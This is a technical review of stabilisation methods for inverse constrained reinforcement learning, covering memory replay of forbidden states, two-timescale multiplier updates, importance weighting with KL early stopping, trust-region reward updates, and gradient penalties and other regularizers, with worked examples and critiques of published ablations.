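*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* gives the clearest example of forgetting in a continuous task. In its Point-Obstacle task, a simulated robot must go around an irregular obstacle to reach a target. With MECL, the network had marked most of the obstacle as forbidden by round 18. By round 26, the policy was close to the expert's paths, but the network no longer marked part of the obstacle as forbidden. By round 30, the policy had moved into the true forbidden area. This is the same relapse as in the three-route example, where the policy reaches C and later returns to A.

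The paper's remedy is to store states instead of policies. After each round, the learner ranks the visited states that the network forbids by their "allowed" scores and saves the lowest-scoring half, third or fifth, depending on the task. It includes the saved states in all later training. Saving only the clearest cases reduces the risk of learning too large a constraint.

The paper tested the method with and without this memory on three tasks, with five runs each. On Point-Obstacle, the version without a memory oscillated constantly after about 2 million steps. On Ant, where the constraint is a straight wall, the memory made little difference. The penalty on forbidden states had a fixed weight in these experiments, so the constraint and the policy can evidently produce the oscillation without a changing multiplier.

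In a follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) first discard trajectories that do not achieve a higher reward than the expert. From the rest, they save in memory the states that are far from every demonstrated state, plus the nearest neighbouring state from each trajectory to sharpen the boundary. The memory therefore mostly excludes data that closely resemble the expert's.

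They also tried replacing the distance rule with a density model, a simpler relative of the normalizing flow. The density model did worse, possibly because four or ten demonstrations are too few to fit one. Gaurav and colleagues used 50 trajectories.

In an experiment where the robot had to infer a speed limit, Peng and Billard's policy broke the limit in 3.5 ± 3.3% of steps, compared with 28.1 ± 19.2% for MECL, over eight runs. The gap is more than three standard errors, so seed variation is unlikely to explain it. But their method also changes the classifier, filters trajectories and adjusts the penalty differently. They report no version without the memory, so the result supports the method as a whole rather than replay in particular.

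### Replay for discriminators in imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning has the same structure, with a discriminator in place of the constraint network, and its theory also relies on past policies. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the learner as choosing reward functions that rate the expert above the whole history of the learner's policies.

Experiments on discriminator memory are harder to interpret. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) trains the discriminator on the last k batches of the agent's play, instead of only the latest, to prevent overfitting to a small dataset. The implementation also runs k rounds of policy training for each discriminator update, so an improvement could come from the additional data or from the less frequent updates.

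Discriminator replay is still in use. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to reasoning in language models, keeping buffers of positive and negative examples across rounds. It also uses extra discriminator updates and limits on the reward, so the full method's performance doesn't isolate the effect of the buffers.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested a different kind of replay in a much larger experiment, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In most environments, agents did better when they never deleted old experience. That experience trained the agent's policy, so the result does not show that a discriminator should keep old data too. Adding expert data to the agent's training helped very little, and it significantly hurt performance on a humanoid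 robot even at one expert example for every 256 of the agent's own.

### The costs of remembering

Storage is a minor problem. Ten HalfCheetah trajectories of 1,000 steps take up about 1 MB, so 125 rounds fit in about 120 MB. Stored policies are smaller still, but the learner has to run them again to get data. Gaurav and colleagues limit these reruns by drawing 50 trajectories from the whole mixture, however many policies it contains.

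Training a new policy from scratch in every round takes more time, but the total was not excessive. HalfCheetah took about 9.5 hours, compared with 7.5 for the 2021 method, and Ant took slightly less time than the 2021 method. Training on these robots lasted only five rounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a long run would take.

Whether old data are stale depends on the method. In the game that Kim and colleagues describe, an old policy is still useful evidence, but only if it was trained well enough to earn more reward than the expert. It then shows behavior that the constraint should rule out. A half-trained policy may have visited safe areas that the expert had no reason to visit, and Peng and Billard's reward filter is meant to exclude such data.

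The likelihood gradient in the 2021 method, by contrast, requires trajectories from a policy that fits the current constraint. Its importance weights can correct for slightly older data, but they are close to zero for trajectories that the network has since learned to forbid. Adding a buffer alone would therefore do little to preserve what the network learned from those trajectories.

Expert-like policies cause a slower problem. In the milder three-route model, a forbidden route's cost rises by u when the policy takes it and falls by d when it does not. If the memory weights all stored rounds equally and the cost changes by their average, then with u = 0.9 and d = 0.1, a route's cost rises only while that route makes up more than 10% of the memory.

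In this model the policy takes A twice and B three times, then stays on C for 61 rounds. As the memory fills with copies of C, A's share drops below 10%, its cost starts to fall, and the policy eventually returns to A for 11 rounds in a row. The memory makes the cycle much slower, but each lapse lasts longer. A researcher who stopped after 50 rounds would conclude that training had converged.

Leaving expert-like data out of the memory prevents this. A and B then keep their shares however long the policy stays on C, and their costs never start to fall. But mistakes can also become permanent. If the learner wrongly stores a safe state that the expert never visited, nothing in the demonstrations will correct the error.

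Peng and Billard's three-dimensional obstacle task shows how large such errors can be. Over 15 runs, their learned constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden region, and the policy broke the true constraint in fewer than 1% of steps. But only 48% of the region the network forbade was truly forbidden. The distance threshold may account for much of this excess, since it sets how far from the demonstrations a state must be before the learner treats it as unsafe. The memory carries the wrongly forbidden states into every later round.

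## Does it help to update the constraint network more slowly?

Slower updates can reduce overshooting because the policy has time to adapt before the constraint changes again. They work only if a small change in the constraint leads to a small change in the policy, and they do not stop the network from forgetting old prohibitions. The most direct evidence in ICRL is one experiment on one simulated robot.

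### Why a slow player steadies a fast one

*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) describes the standard way to solve a constrained problem as three nested loops. The inner loop simulates episodes, the middle loop trains the policy until it settles, and the outer loop updates the multiplier once. The two-timescale method updates the policy and multiplier in parallel but takes much smaller steps for the multiplier. The multiplier is then almost constant while the policy adapts, so the policy stays close to its best response to the current multiplier.

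The one-decision problem shows when this works. Subtract κp²/2 from the reward, so that the best p changes smoothly with λ. If the policy's step size is a and the multiplier's is b, and both are small, the pair settles without circling when

b/a ≤ κ²/(4c²)

With c = 1 and κ = 0.2, the multiplier overshoots before settling unless it is at least 100 times slower than the policy.

Without the added curvature, κ is zero and no ratio is small enough. Slowing the multiplier can even make the policy worse. For example, with c = 1, both step sizes at 0.1, and λ starting 0.02 away from its correct value, the policy swings by about 0.02 in each direction. If the multiplier's step size drops to 0.001, the policy swings by about 0.2, because it keeps moving while λ slowly returns to its correct value. Each cycle also takes about 628 steps instead of 63.

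Slower updates have a similar limit in the three-route example. In its milder version, dividing both the rise u and the fall d in a route's cost by ten delays the build-up. But the policy takes the forbidden routes just as often in the long run, because their share of rounds depends only on the ratio of d to u. If the policy is partly random and shifts gradually between routes, updating the constraint slowly ends the switching. The policy then settles on fixed probabilities equal to the old long-run shares, so it still takes A and B some of the time.

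### The step-size conditions

In *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, Borkar (2005) applied the theory of multiple timescales to constrained reinforcement learning. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates future rewards or costs. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023), Borkar's version used look-up tables and long-run average costs.

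Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed the version that Anwar and colleagues use for policy training. If the step sizes at update k are η_π(k) for the policy and η_λ(k) for the multiplier, the conditions are:

Σ η_π(k) = Σ η_λ(k) = ∞

Σ (η_π(k)² + η_λ(k)²) < ∞

η_λ(k) / η_π(k) → 0

The first condition lets both variables move as far as they need to. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random errors to average out. The third makes the multiplier's step size shrink toward zero relative to the policy's. The step sizes η_π(k) = 1/k^0.6 and η_λ(k) = 1/k meet all three conditions. With these, the multiplier's step size is 6% of the policy's after 1,000 updates and 0.4% after a million.

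The critic must update faster than the policy, which in turn must update faster than the multiplier. This order doesn't include a constraint network because the theory takes the cost as given. In ICRL, the network would naturally update slowest, since the correct multiplier depends on the current cost, but these theorems do not cover that fourth level.

Even for a fixed cost, the theorem only guarantees convergence to a fixed point, which may not be the best policy. To guarantee that the final policy is safe, Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the expected cost is within the budget. This assumption fails for a sigmoid constraint network with a budget of zero, because no policy is within the budget.

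### Why practical training falls outside the theorem

Most implementations use constant step sizes, so the ratio between the two speeds never shrinks. The sum of the squared step sizes is also infinite, so random errors never die out. Training may still end up near a solution, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The robot experiments of Tessler and colleagues differed from the theory. They set the multiplier's learning rate 600 times lower than the policy's and multiplied that lower rate by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update "to avoid oscillations". A million updates would reduce it by only 0.1%, so it was effectively constant. They also set the critic's learning rate to half the policy's, although the theory requires the critic to learn faster.

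The task was to keep average motor torque below 25%. Three of the six robots finished slightly above the limit, at 25.2% to 26.7%, while Ant finished at 15.2%. A multiplier that is still adjusting could leave torque either above the limit or well below it.

Neural networks can also violate the proof's assumptions. The textbook theorem behind the proof requires the fast variable to have a single resting point for each value of the slow variable, and that point must shift smoothly as the slow variable changes. A neural policy can have several resting points. In HalfCheetah, running forward and running backward are probably separate local optima, so a small increase in the penalty can make the best behaviour jump from one to the other. The proof's argument about the critic is reliable in the tabular case, but not for neural networks in general. The 2023 analysis assumes a critic that is linear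 in fixed features.

### Ways to slow the constraint network

A researcher can slow the updates by lowering the constraint network's learning rate, taking fewer constraint steps after each policy phase, or stopping those steps early when the network has changed too much. The first two settings are chosen in advance, while early stopping adjusts the number of steps in each round.

Learning rates alone do not show which part changes fastest. For HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues list 0.0003 for the policy, 0.1 for the multiplier and 0.01 for the constraint network. The policy has the lowest rate but takes many more steps, and the multiplier's rate applies to an excess cost instead of a network gradient.

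The schedules for HalfCheetah differ widely:

| Method | Simulator steps per round | Constraint updates per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, as rerun by Gaurav and colleagues | 10,000 | Up to 10 in the original settings | 125 |
| Gaurav and colleagues | About 200,000 | 20 to 25 small passes | 5 |
| Hugessen and colleagues | 5,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Hugessen and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards randomness. The policy takes one gradient step per simulator step, so it takes about 5,000 gradient steps for each one the constraint network takes.

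Both groups train the constraint network with Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 can move a weight by about 0.1. Hugessen and colleagues use a rate of 0.0001, and in their schedule a weight can move about that far over the entire run of 5 million simulator steps. These are rough upper limits because steps in opposite directions cancel, and the comparison is inexact because the two groups use different networks.

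Hugessen and colleagues chose between two constraint learning rates for each task. They used 0.0001 for HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker, and 0.001 for the pendulum and Swimmer. This was the only setting they tuned, but they give no results for the rejected rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. When they rebuilt the 2021 method with SAC, they found no combination of constraint and multiplier learning rates that worked consistently across tasks.

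Updating less often also leaves time to collect fresh data. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that frequent multiplier updates on data from many older policies caused significant overshoot. Using only data from the current policy avoids this, but the algorithm must then either estimate the cost from very few samples or freeze the policy while it collects more.

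### Where the importance weights come from

The 2021 method takes several constraint steps after each policy phase. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the constraint, because it trained on the old one. The correction follows from the maximum-entropy formula, which gives a trajectory these probabilities before and after the constraint changes:

P_old(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ_old(τ) / Z_old

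P_new(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ_new(τ) / Z_new

Dividing the second by the first cancels the reward:

P_new(τ) / P_old(τ) = [ζ_new(τ) / ζ_old(τ)] · [Z_old / Z_new]

The first factor is the importance weight w(τ). Its average over trajectories from the old policy is Z_new/Z_old, so any average under the new constraint can be calculated from old data:

E_new[f] = E_old[w f] / E_old[w]

Anwar and colleagues simplify this by assuming that Z barely changes, which removes the denominator, and by weighting each step separately by ζ_new(s, a)/ζ_old(s, a) instead of weighting the whole trajectory. If a state's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 during the round, the policy's visits to it count for a third as much in the next update, so a score that has already dropped a long way falls more slowly.

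Per-step and trajectory weights can differ greatly over a long episode. If every step's score in a 1,000-step trajectory falls from 0.99 to 0.98, each step has a weight of about 0.99, but the whole trajectory has a weight of about 0.00004. Per-step weights avoid such extreme values but introduce some bias.

Both versions assume that the policy's probabilities shift gradually as scores change. The listed settings include no bonus for randomness, so the real policy may abruptly stop taking a route.

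### When early stopping ends the round

Large changes make the weights unreliable, so Anwar and colleagues limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has two directions. With averages over trajectories from the old policy, and w̄ for the average weight, the exact values are:

KL(old, new) = log w̄ − average of log w

KL(new, old) = (average of w log w) / w̄ − log w̄

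After each constraint step, the program calculates upper bounds on these values in the forward and reverse directions. If the forward bound reaches 10 or the reverse bound reaches 2.5, the round ends and the next policy phase begins. The program keeps the step that reached the limit.

The published forward bound on KL divergence, 2 log w̄, is faulty because it can be negative, and KL divergence is never negative. This happens whenever scores mostly fall, since the average weight w̄ is then below 1. The derivation also defines the weight inconsistently, as new over old in one place and old over new in another. If the code follows the published formula, the forward check has no effect when scores fall, which is the usual case.

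The reverse bound is valid:

average of (w − w̄) log w, divided by w̄

Suppose the policy takes route A in 90% of episodes and route C in 10%, and the constraint updates lower only A's score. The bound reaches 2.5 when A's trajectory score has fallen to 2.8% of its old value. A maximum-entropy policy for the new constraint would then take A in only 20% of episodes, so the limit allows a large change in behaviour. But in a 1,000-step episode, A's per-step scores need to fall by an average of only 0.36% to reach the limit, so early stopping can end a round when those scores have hardly changed.

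### The HalfCheetah ablation

Anwar and colleagues tested importance weights and early stopping on HalfCheetah, switching each on and off in all four combinations. For each combination, they varied the maximum number of constraint steps per round and averaged the results over five seeds. They conclude that both are important to the method's success.

The results appear only as learning curves, with no table of final values. The shaded bands show standard errors, which are narrower than the spread between individual runs. The plots also mark the best reward and lowest violation level that the full method achieved, which are hard for an average curve to match.

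The experiment also does not show that these two parts work better than updating the constraint network more slowly. All versions used the learning rate listed for the full method, and a lower one might have helped the versions without early stopping. Neither part has any effect in a schedule with one constraint step per round, like that of Hugessen and colleagues. The weights all equal 1 before the first step, and early stopping can act only after that step, when the round is already over.

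### A trust region for reward updates

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit changes to a learned reward instead of a learned constraint. Their theoretical method is TRRO and their practical algorithm is PIRO. Both try to increase the likelihood of the expert's actions. Up to a constant, this likelihood equals

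ℓ(θ) = J(πE, r_θ) − J(π_θ, r_θ)

where J includes a bonus for randomness and π_θ is the best policy for the reward r_θ. Testing a new reward exactly would require training a new policy, so TRRO keeps the old one:

ℓ_old(θ) = J(πE, r_θ) − J(π_old, r_θ)

This substitute has the same value and slope as ℓ at the current reward. Further away it is too optimistic, because the old policy is not the best response to the new reward. The main theorem bounds the error:

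ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − Cε

Here ε is the largest change in reward for any state and action. With |A| actions, rewards no larger than R and discount factor γ, the constant is

C = 2|A|/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)|A|R + (γ − γ² + 2)|A| log|A|]/(1 − γ)⁴

TRRO picks the reward that maximizes the right-hand side. Keeping the current reward gives the current likelihood, so the maximum cannot be lower. If policy training is exact, the likelihood therefore never falls.

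But this guarantee has no practical use, because the maximum is always at ε = 0, so TRRO followed exactly would never change the reward. A reward change of size ε can raise ℓ_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and the penalty Cε is always larger. With the paper's values for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the gain is at most 20ε and the penalty is about 111,374ε. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a method can get stuck at its current reward, but they don't point out that TRRO always does.

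PIRO replaces C with an adjustable weight μ. Each round has three parts:

1. SAC trains the policy on the current reward.
2. The reward network takes one or more gradient steps to increase ℓ_old minus μ times the size of the reward change, measured on sampled data.
3. If the change was well above a target, μ rises. If it was well below, μ falls.

On CartPole, the final reward was 313.6 with the adjustable weight and 19.1 with the theoretical constant. PIRO had a higher average reward than every competing method on eight of nine robot tasks, over five runs each, but it still fluctuated on the maze tasks. Chen and colleagues judge stability from the learning curves and give no numerical measure of it, and their reward table has no error margins.

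It is unclear whether the penalty caused these gains. The listed settings use one reward update per round on all nine tasks. At the start of a round the reward has not changed, so the penalty is zero and its gradient is undefined. The penalty could affect only later updates in the same round, and these settings include none. If the code matches the settings, PIRO on these tasks is ordinary alternating training with a low reward learning rate. That would also explain why changing the penalty's settings made little difference in the sensitivity tests.

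There appears to be no published test of TRRO or PIRO on constraints. Such a test should be possible, because Hugessen and colleagues prove that learning a cost is equivalent to learning a reward if the cost can take any scale. However, the TRRO bound requires a limit on the size of the reward. A version with a separate multiplier λ would also have to limit changes in the product λc, because a jump in λ disturbs the policy as much as a jump in the network's output.

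### What slow updates cost

If the network moves a tenth as far per round, it needs about ten times as many rounds to build up the same cost, and the policy keeps breaking the constraint in the meantime. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) lists the slow multiplier and violations during training among the main problems of Lagrangian methods. In a simulator these violations only waste time, but they could be dangerous on a real robot.

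Updating the constraint network slowly also lets the policy settle on the unconstrained optimum first. In HalfCheetah, the policy can become good at running backward while the learned cost is still close to zero. Without a bonus for randomness, it may then rarely try running forward, so a later penalty has to undo established behavior. Hugessen and colleagues tried to reduce this early bias with resets.

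Their own results suggest that an unconstrained start is not always harmful. In the versions with separate critics for reward and cost, they found that it helped to train the policy without the learned cost for the first 500,000 steps, a tenth of the run. An ICRL policy also has to discover high-reward forbidden behaviour before the constraint network can learn to forbid it. SAC's bonus for randomness may make it easier to train the policy out of that behaviour later.

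Tessler and colleagues warn that an agent that starts with a strong penalty may concentrate on satisfying the constraint, ignore the reward and get stuck. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, their HalfCheetah agent earned a reward of −0.4, compared with 1,547 when the weight started at zero and rose slowly. The fixed weight may have been too high throughout training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting with a low weight.

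## Do gradient penalties and other limits on the constraint network help?

Limits on the constraint network can stabilize training, but most of the evidence comes from image generation and imitation learning. No published ICRL experiment appears to isolate the effect of a gradient penalty or spectral normalization, the two usual ways to keep a network's output from changing too sharply with its input. The best direct evidence supports a different limit, which keeps the learned cost low on the expert's data.

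### Why steepness matters

A network is steep where a small change in its input causes a large change in its output. Limiting steepness restricts how much the cost varies between neighbouring states within a round, whereas the trust region of Chen and colleagues limits how far a learned reward moves between rounds.

Suppose HalfCheetah spends a 1,000-step episode near the edge of the forbidden region, and a policy update moves it 0.02 units further left. If the learned cost rises by 1 per unit of distance, the episode's total cost goes up by 20. If it rises by 25 per unit, the total goes up by 500. With a multiplier step size of 0.1, the first change adds 2 to λ and the second adds 50, so the same small policy change leads to a much larger penalty when the learned cost is steeper.

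A gradient penalty discourages this by adding a term to the network's loss:

w · average of (‖∇c(s, a)‖ − k)²

Here ‖∇c‖ is the slope of the cost with respect to the state and action, and w sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 0, the penalty favours a flat network. With k = 1, the original choice for GANs (generative adversarial networks), it penalizes slopes both below and above 1. Implementations measure the slope at the expert's data, at the policy's data, or at random points on lines between the two.

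Spectral normalization limits the slope directly by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. With common activation functions, the slope of the whole network then cannot exceed 1.

The cost of a hard constraint jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, so its slope there is infinite. If the slope is limited to 1, the cost takes at least one unit of input distance to rise from 0 to 1. In the benchmark's pendulum task, that distance is 200 times the width of the strip where the agent can safely earn the full reward. Rescaling the inputs changes this ratio, so the right penalty strength depends on the task's units.

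### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show what a gradient penalty does in a two-parameter example. The generator produces a single point at position θ, and the real data are a single point at 0. The discriminator gives position x the score ψx, so ψ is its slope. The generator is trained to lower its point's score, and the discriminator is trained to raise it. In ICRL terms, θ is where the policy goes, 0 is where the expert goes, and ψx is the learned cost.

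If θ starts above 0, the slope grows and pushes the generator toward the data. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair moves in a circle, much like the policy and multiplier in the one-decision problem.

The eigenvalues of the update rule describe the motion near the resting point θ = ψ = 0. A negative real part means that the distance shrinks, and an imaginary part means that the pair circles. With the standard GAN loss, the eigenvalues are ±0.5i, so the pair circles without getting closer. A zero-centred gradient penalty adds γψ²/2 to the discriminator's loss and changes the eigenvalues to

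−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Closed circle |
| 0.3 | −0.15 ± 0.48i | Inward spiral, 86% closer after each turn |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Straight in, at the fastest rate |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | Straight in, but slower than the spiral at 0.3 |

Simultaneous updates with a finite step size h also converge if the penalty γ is greater than h/4. At h = 0.1, γ must exceed 0.025.

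The penalty has to be centred on zero. Mescheder and colleagues found that the original version, with k = 1, does not converge on this example, because it pulls the slope toward 1 or −1, while the slope at equilibrium must be 0. Giving the generator and the discriminator different speeds did not help either. For realistic networks, they prove convergence only when training starts close enough to equilibrium, and they assume that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the two-number analysis to a newer loss and reaches the same result.

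A constraint differs from a GAN discriminator because it can't become flat at the end of training. The policy earns reward for breaking the constraint, so the cost must keep pushing back. A small change to the example shows the consequence. Suppose the policy earns g for each unit it moves to the right and maximizes gθ − ψθ, while the constraint maximizes ψθ − γψ²/2. Both now rest where

ψ = g and θ = γg

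With g = 1 and γ = 0.3, the policy settles 0.3 units past the expert's position. A stronger penalty damps the circling more but leaves a larger violation.

### What happened in imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning is the well-tested method most similar to ICRL. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) explains why steepness could be a particular problem when the agent learns from stored experience. A discriminator that overfits puts narrow peaks of reward on the expert's data points. The critic, which is trained partly on its own predictions, learns these peaks, and the policy then shifts toward them.

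Their experiments used five base seeds per task. Without a gradient penalty, agents trained on stored experience collected almost no reward, and spectral normalization alone helped only slightly. With the penalty, they came close to the expert's performance. The penalty made a large difference on every robot task except the easiest. Agents trained only on fresh data could learn without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they peaked sooner that way. The penalty still gave the best result on Humanoid, the hardest task. The difference between stored and fresh data matters for ICRL because the 2021 method and MECL train on fresh data with PPO, while Hugessen and colleagues use SAC, which reuses old data.

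Blondé and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how steep the critic can be for a given steepness of the reward. The limit is too low, because the proof drops the cross terms when it squares a sum. If a robot always stays where it starts and the discount factor is 0.99, any difference in reward between two starting points repeats at every step, so their long-run values differ by 100 times that amount. The published formula allows a factor of only about 7. Correcting the error strengthens their practical point, because steepness in the reward builds up even more than they calculated.

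A larger 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which compared seven discriminator regularizers, contradicted the claim that a penalty is necessary. Spectral normalization performed best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay (pulling weights toward zero) were about equal and only slightly behind. Agents did very well without a regularizer on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, but regularizers mattered on Humanoid and on robotic hand tasks.

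The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Without a regularizer, the best discriminator learning rate was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate acts as a regularizer. Blondé and colleagues tested a single configuration, so their result shows that the penalty made that setup work, but not that every setup needs one. In a later version of their paper, they respond that dropout and weight decay also smooth the network indirectly, but that doesn't explain the good results without any regularizer.

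Regularizers helped more when the demonstrations came from people. The experts in ICRL's robot benchmark are trained agents, so a regularizer may help more with recordings of human drivers than it does on those tasks.

More recent results are mixed:

- *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) reports more stable training with a gradient penalty, on a walking humanoid and on a task where a robot picks up a cube. The penalty applies to the network that estimates long-run value.
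- *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) paused the policy and kept training the discriminator. The rewards still varied widely, so a moving policy is not the only source of instability.
- *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compared its new method, DAIL, with standard adversarial imitation under five regularization settings, including none. DAIL won in three of them, so the choice of regularizer can change which method looks better.

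Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DecompGAIL*, note that regularizers curb overfitting in imitation with many agents but make the discriminator less expressive. That could be a problem for a hard constraint, which needs a sharp boundary. In traffic simulation, they trace much of the instability to irrelevant inputs. For example, a car that drives well can get a low score because two of its neighbours collide. They therefore score each car separately against the road and each neighbour, which removes the misleading information without smoothing the network. A constraint network that takes in the full state of a busy road could have the same problem.

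It is also unclear whether spectral normalization works by making the network smoother. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to networks that estimate long-run value. Gradient penalties did not match its performance even after extensive tuning, and a limit looser than a maximum slope of 1 also worked well. The benefit may come partly from how the normalization changes the size of the training steps.

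### Limits that ICRL methods already use

ICRL papers mostly limit the size of the cost rather than its gradient. Anwar and colleagues expect their constraint network to overfit when data are limited, so they penalize large constraints.

Kim and colleagues keep the cost between 0 and 1, so the network can never reach their target of −1 for the expert's data. This has a useful side effect. If a state had its own independent cost, e expert visits and m learner visits would give it a best cost of

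c = (m − e)/(m + e), or 0 if that is negative

With the unreachable target of −1, a safe state with 10 expert visits and 11 learner visits gets a cost of 0.05, whereas an ordinary classifier would give it 0.52. The target therefore keeps costs low in states that both the expert and the learner visit, which reduces the risk of forbidding everything.

They also pass the constraint value through a logarithm, which compresses large values, and say this is important for stable training. They list no gradient penalty or spectral normalization and report no comparison without the logarithm.

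### Replacing clipping with a penalty on expert cost

The most informative experiment is the ablation by Hugessen and colleagues, run on the benchmark's five robot tasks with five seeds each. They train without a multiplier, so the policy maximizes r − c and the constraint network learns the scale of the cost. This removes the sigmoid's upper limit, and something else has to limit the cost.

The baseline clips the network's output to the range from 0 to 20 and rescales rewards using a running mean and variance. Clipping can block learning. If the network's raw output for a forbidden state is −3, the clipped cost is 0, and it would still be 0 if the raw output were slightly higher. The gradient is therefore zero, so training on that state does not correct its score.

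The alternative uses a leaky ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones without cutting them off. It also adds an L2 penalty, which is 0.1 times the average squared cost on the expert's data. The penalty leaves costs elsewhere free to grow. (The printed loss adds the penalty to a quantity that the network is supposed to maximize, so one of its signs is presumably wrong.)

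For a single state with an independent cost, the network minimizes

e·c − m·c + 0.1·e·c²

Without the squared term at the end, the loss is linear in c, so even a tiny imbalance in visits pushes the cost to one end of its range. The squared term gives the loss a minimum at c = 5(m/e − 1).

| Expert visits | Policy visits | Cost with clipping | Cost with the L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | Rises to 20 | Settles at 0.5 |
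| 10 | 10 | Stays where it is | Returns to 0 |
| 10 | 9 | Falls to 0 | Drifts slightly below 0 |
| 0 | 10 | Rises to 20 | Rises without limit |

The penalty adds the curvature that the linear game between policy and cost lacks, but only in states the expert visits. It limits the size of the cost in those states, not its slope, so the cost can still rise sharply just outside them. It therefore suits a hard constraint better than a gradient penalty does.

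Replacing clipping with this design gave the largest improvement in the ablation. With all tasks pooled, it significantly raised feasible reward on three of four summary statistics, all but the median. The violation rate rose slightly, but not significantly on any of the four. The effect was largest on Walker.

The comparison changes the activation function, the reward rescaling and the L2 penalty at once, so any of them could have produced the gain. Blondé and colleagues tested two ways of rescaling returns in imitation learning. Neither helped, and both did significantly worse on Hopper and Walker, probably because the running statistics lag behind a changing reward. Some of the improvement on Walker could therefore come from dropping the rescaling. Testing three more variants, each with only one of these changes, would show how much each contributes.

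There is some theoretical support for a different version of the squared penalty. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies imitation learning with a squared penalty on the learned reward, measured on both expert and learner data, and a penalty on changes in the policy. It proves that the regularized gap between learner and expert shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of training episodes and N is the number of expert trajectories.

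Penalizing both kinds of data would change the last row of the table. With the same penalty strength of 0.1, a state that only the policy visits would have a cost of at most 5. This keeps the cost from growing without limit, but if breaking the constraint yields more than 5 in reward per step, the policy would keep breaking it. Penalizing only the expert's data avoids this cap.

### Separate critics, resets and batch normalization

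In the baseline, one critic predicts the combined future value of reward and cost, so every cost update also disturbs its reward predictions. Hugessen and colleagues tried separate critics for reward and cost, with the policy acting on the difference between their predictions. On its own, this change slightly lowered feasible reward and left the violation rate about the same.

Resetting the last layer did not help on its own either. Combined with separate critics, it slightly improved most statistics, though only some of the differences were significant. The combination probably helped because it resets only the cost critic, which can then adapt to the new constraint while the reward critic keeps what it has learned. With a single critic, a reset probably also discards useful information about the reward.

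The gains were clearest on the pendulum and HalfCheetah, but results there varied widely between seeds. The versions with separate critics also started training without the learned cost, so their results do not show the effect of the critics alone.

Hugessen and colleagues also tried batch normalization on the network's output, hoping to prevent vanishing gradients. It did so poorly that they left it out of the main results and show only its learning curves. It may have done poorly because expert and policy data were processed in separate batches, though the paper does not specify how the batches were formed. Batch normalization subtracts a batch's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a state's cost depends on the other states in the batch. Separate expert and policy batches would end up with the same average cost, and the loss, which is the difference between those averages,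 would carry almost no information.

Blondé and colleagues also found that applying batch normalization to the discriminator's input mostly reduced performance. In image generation, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) found that batch normalization in the discriminator made results worse. It also found that gradient penalties could improve results without stabilizing training.

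### What changes when there is a multiplier

These results may not carry over to methods with a multiplier λ, because their policies respond to λc rather than c alone. Suppose spectral normalization keeps the slope of c below 1. If the flatter cost lets the policy exceed its budget, λ rises. At λ = 50, the slope of λc can be as high as 50, so limiting c no longer keeps the slope that the policy responds to small. A useful limit would have to apply to λc, or λ would need its own limit.

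An L2 penalty on expert cost could help or hurt. In the 2021 method, λ keeps rising when the budget is zero, and lower costs on safe steps would slow that rise. But the network shares its weights across states, so the penalty can also lower the cost of forbidden states next to the expert's path. With a positive fixed budget, the policy's cost could then fall below the budget, and λ would fall, even though the policy still violates the true constraint. With a sigmoid output, the penalty would also barely lower the cost of a safe state that the network already classifies as clearly forbidden, because the gradient there is almost zero.

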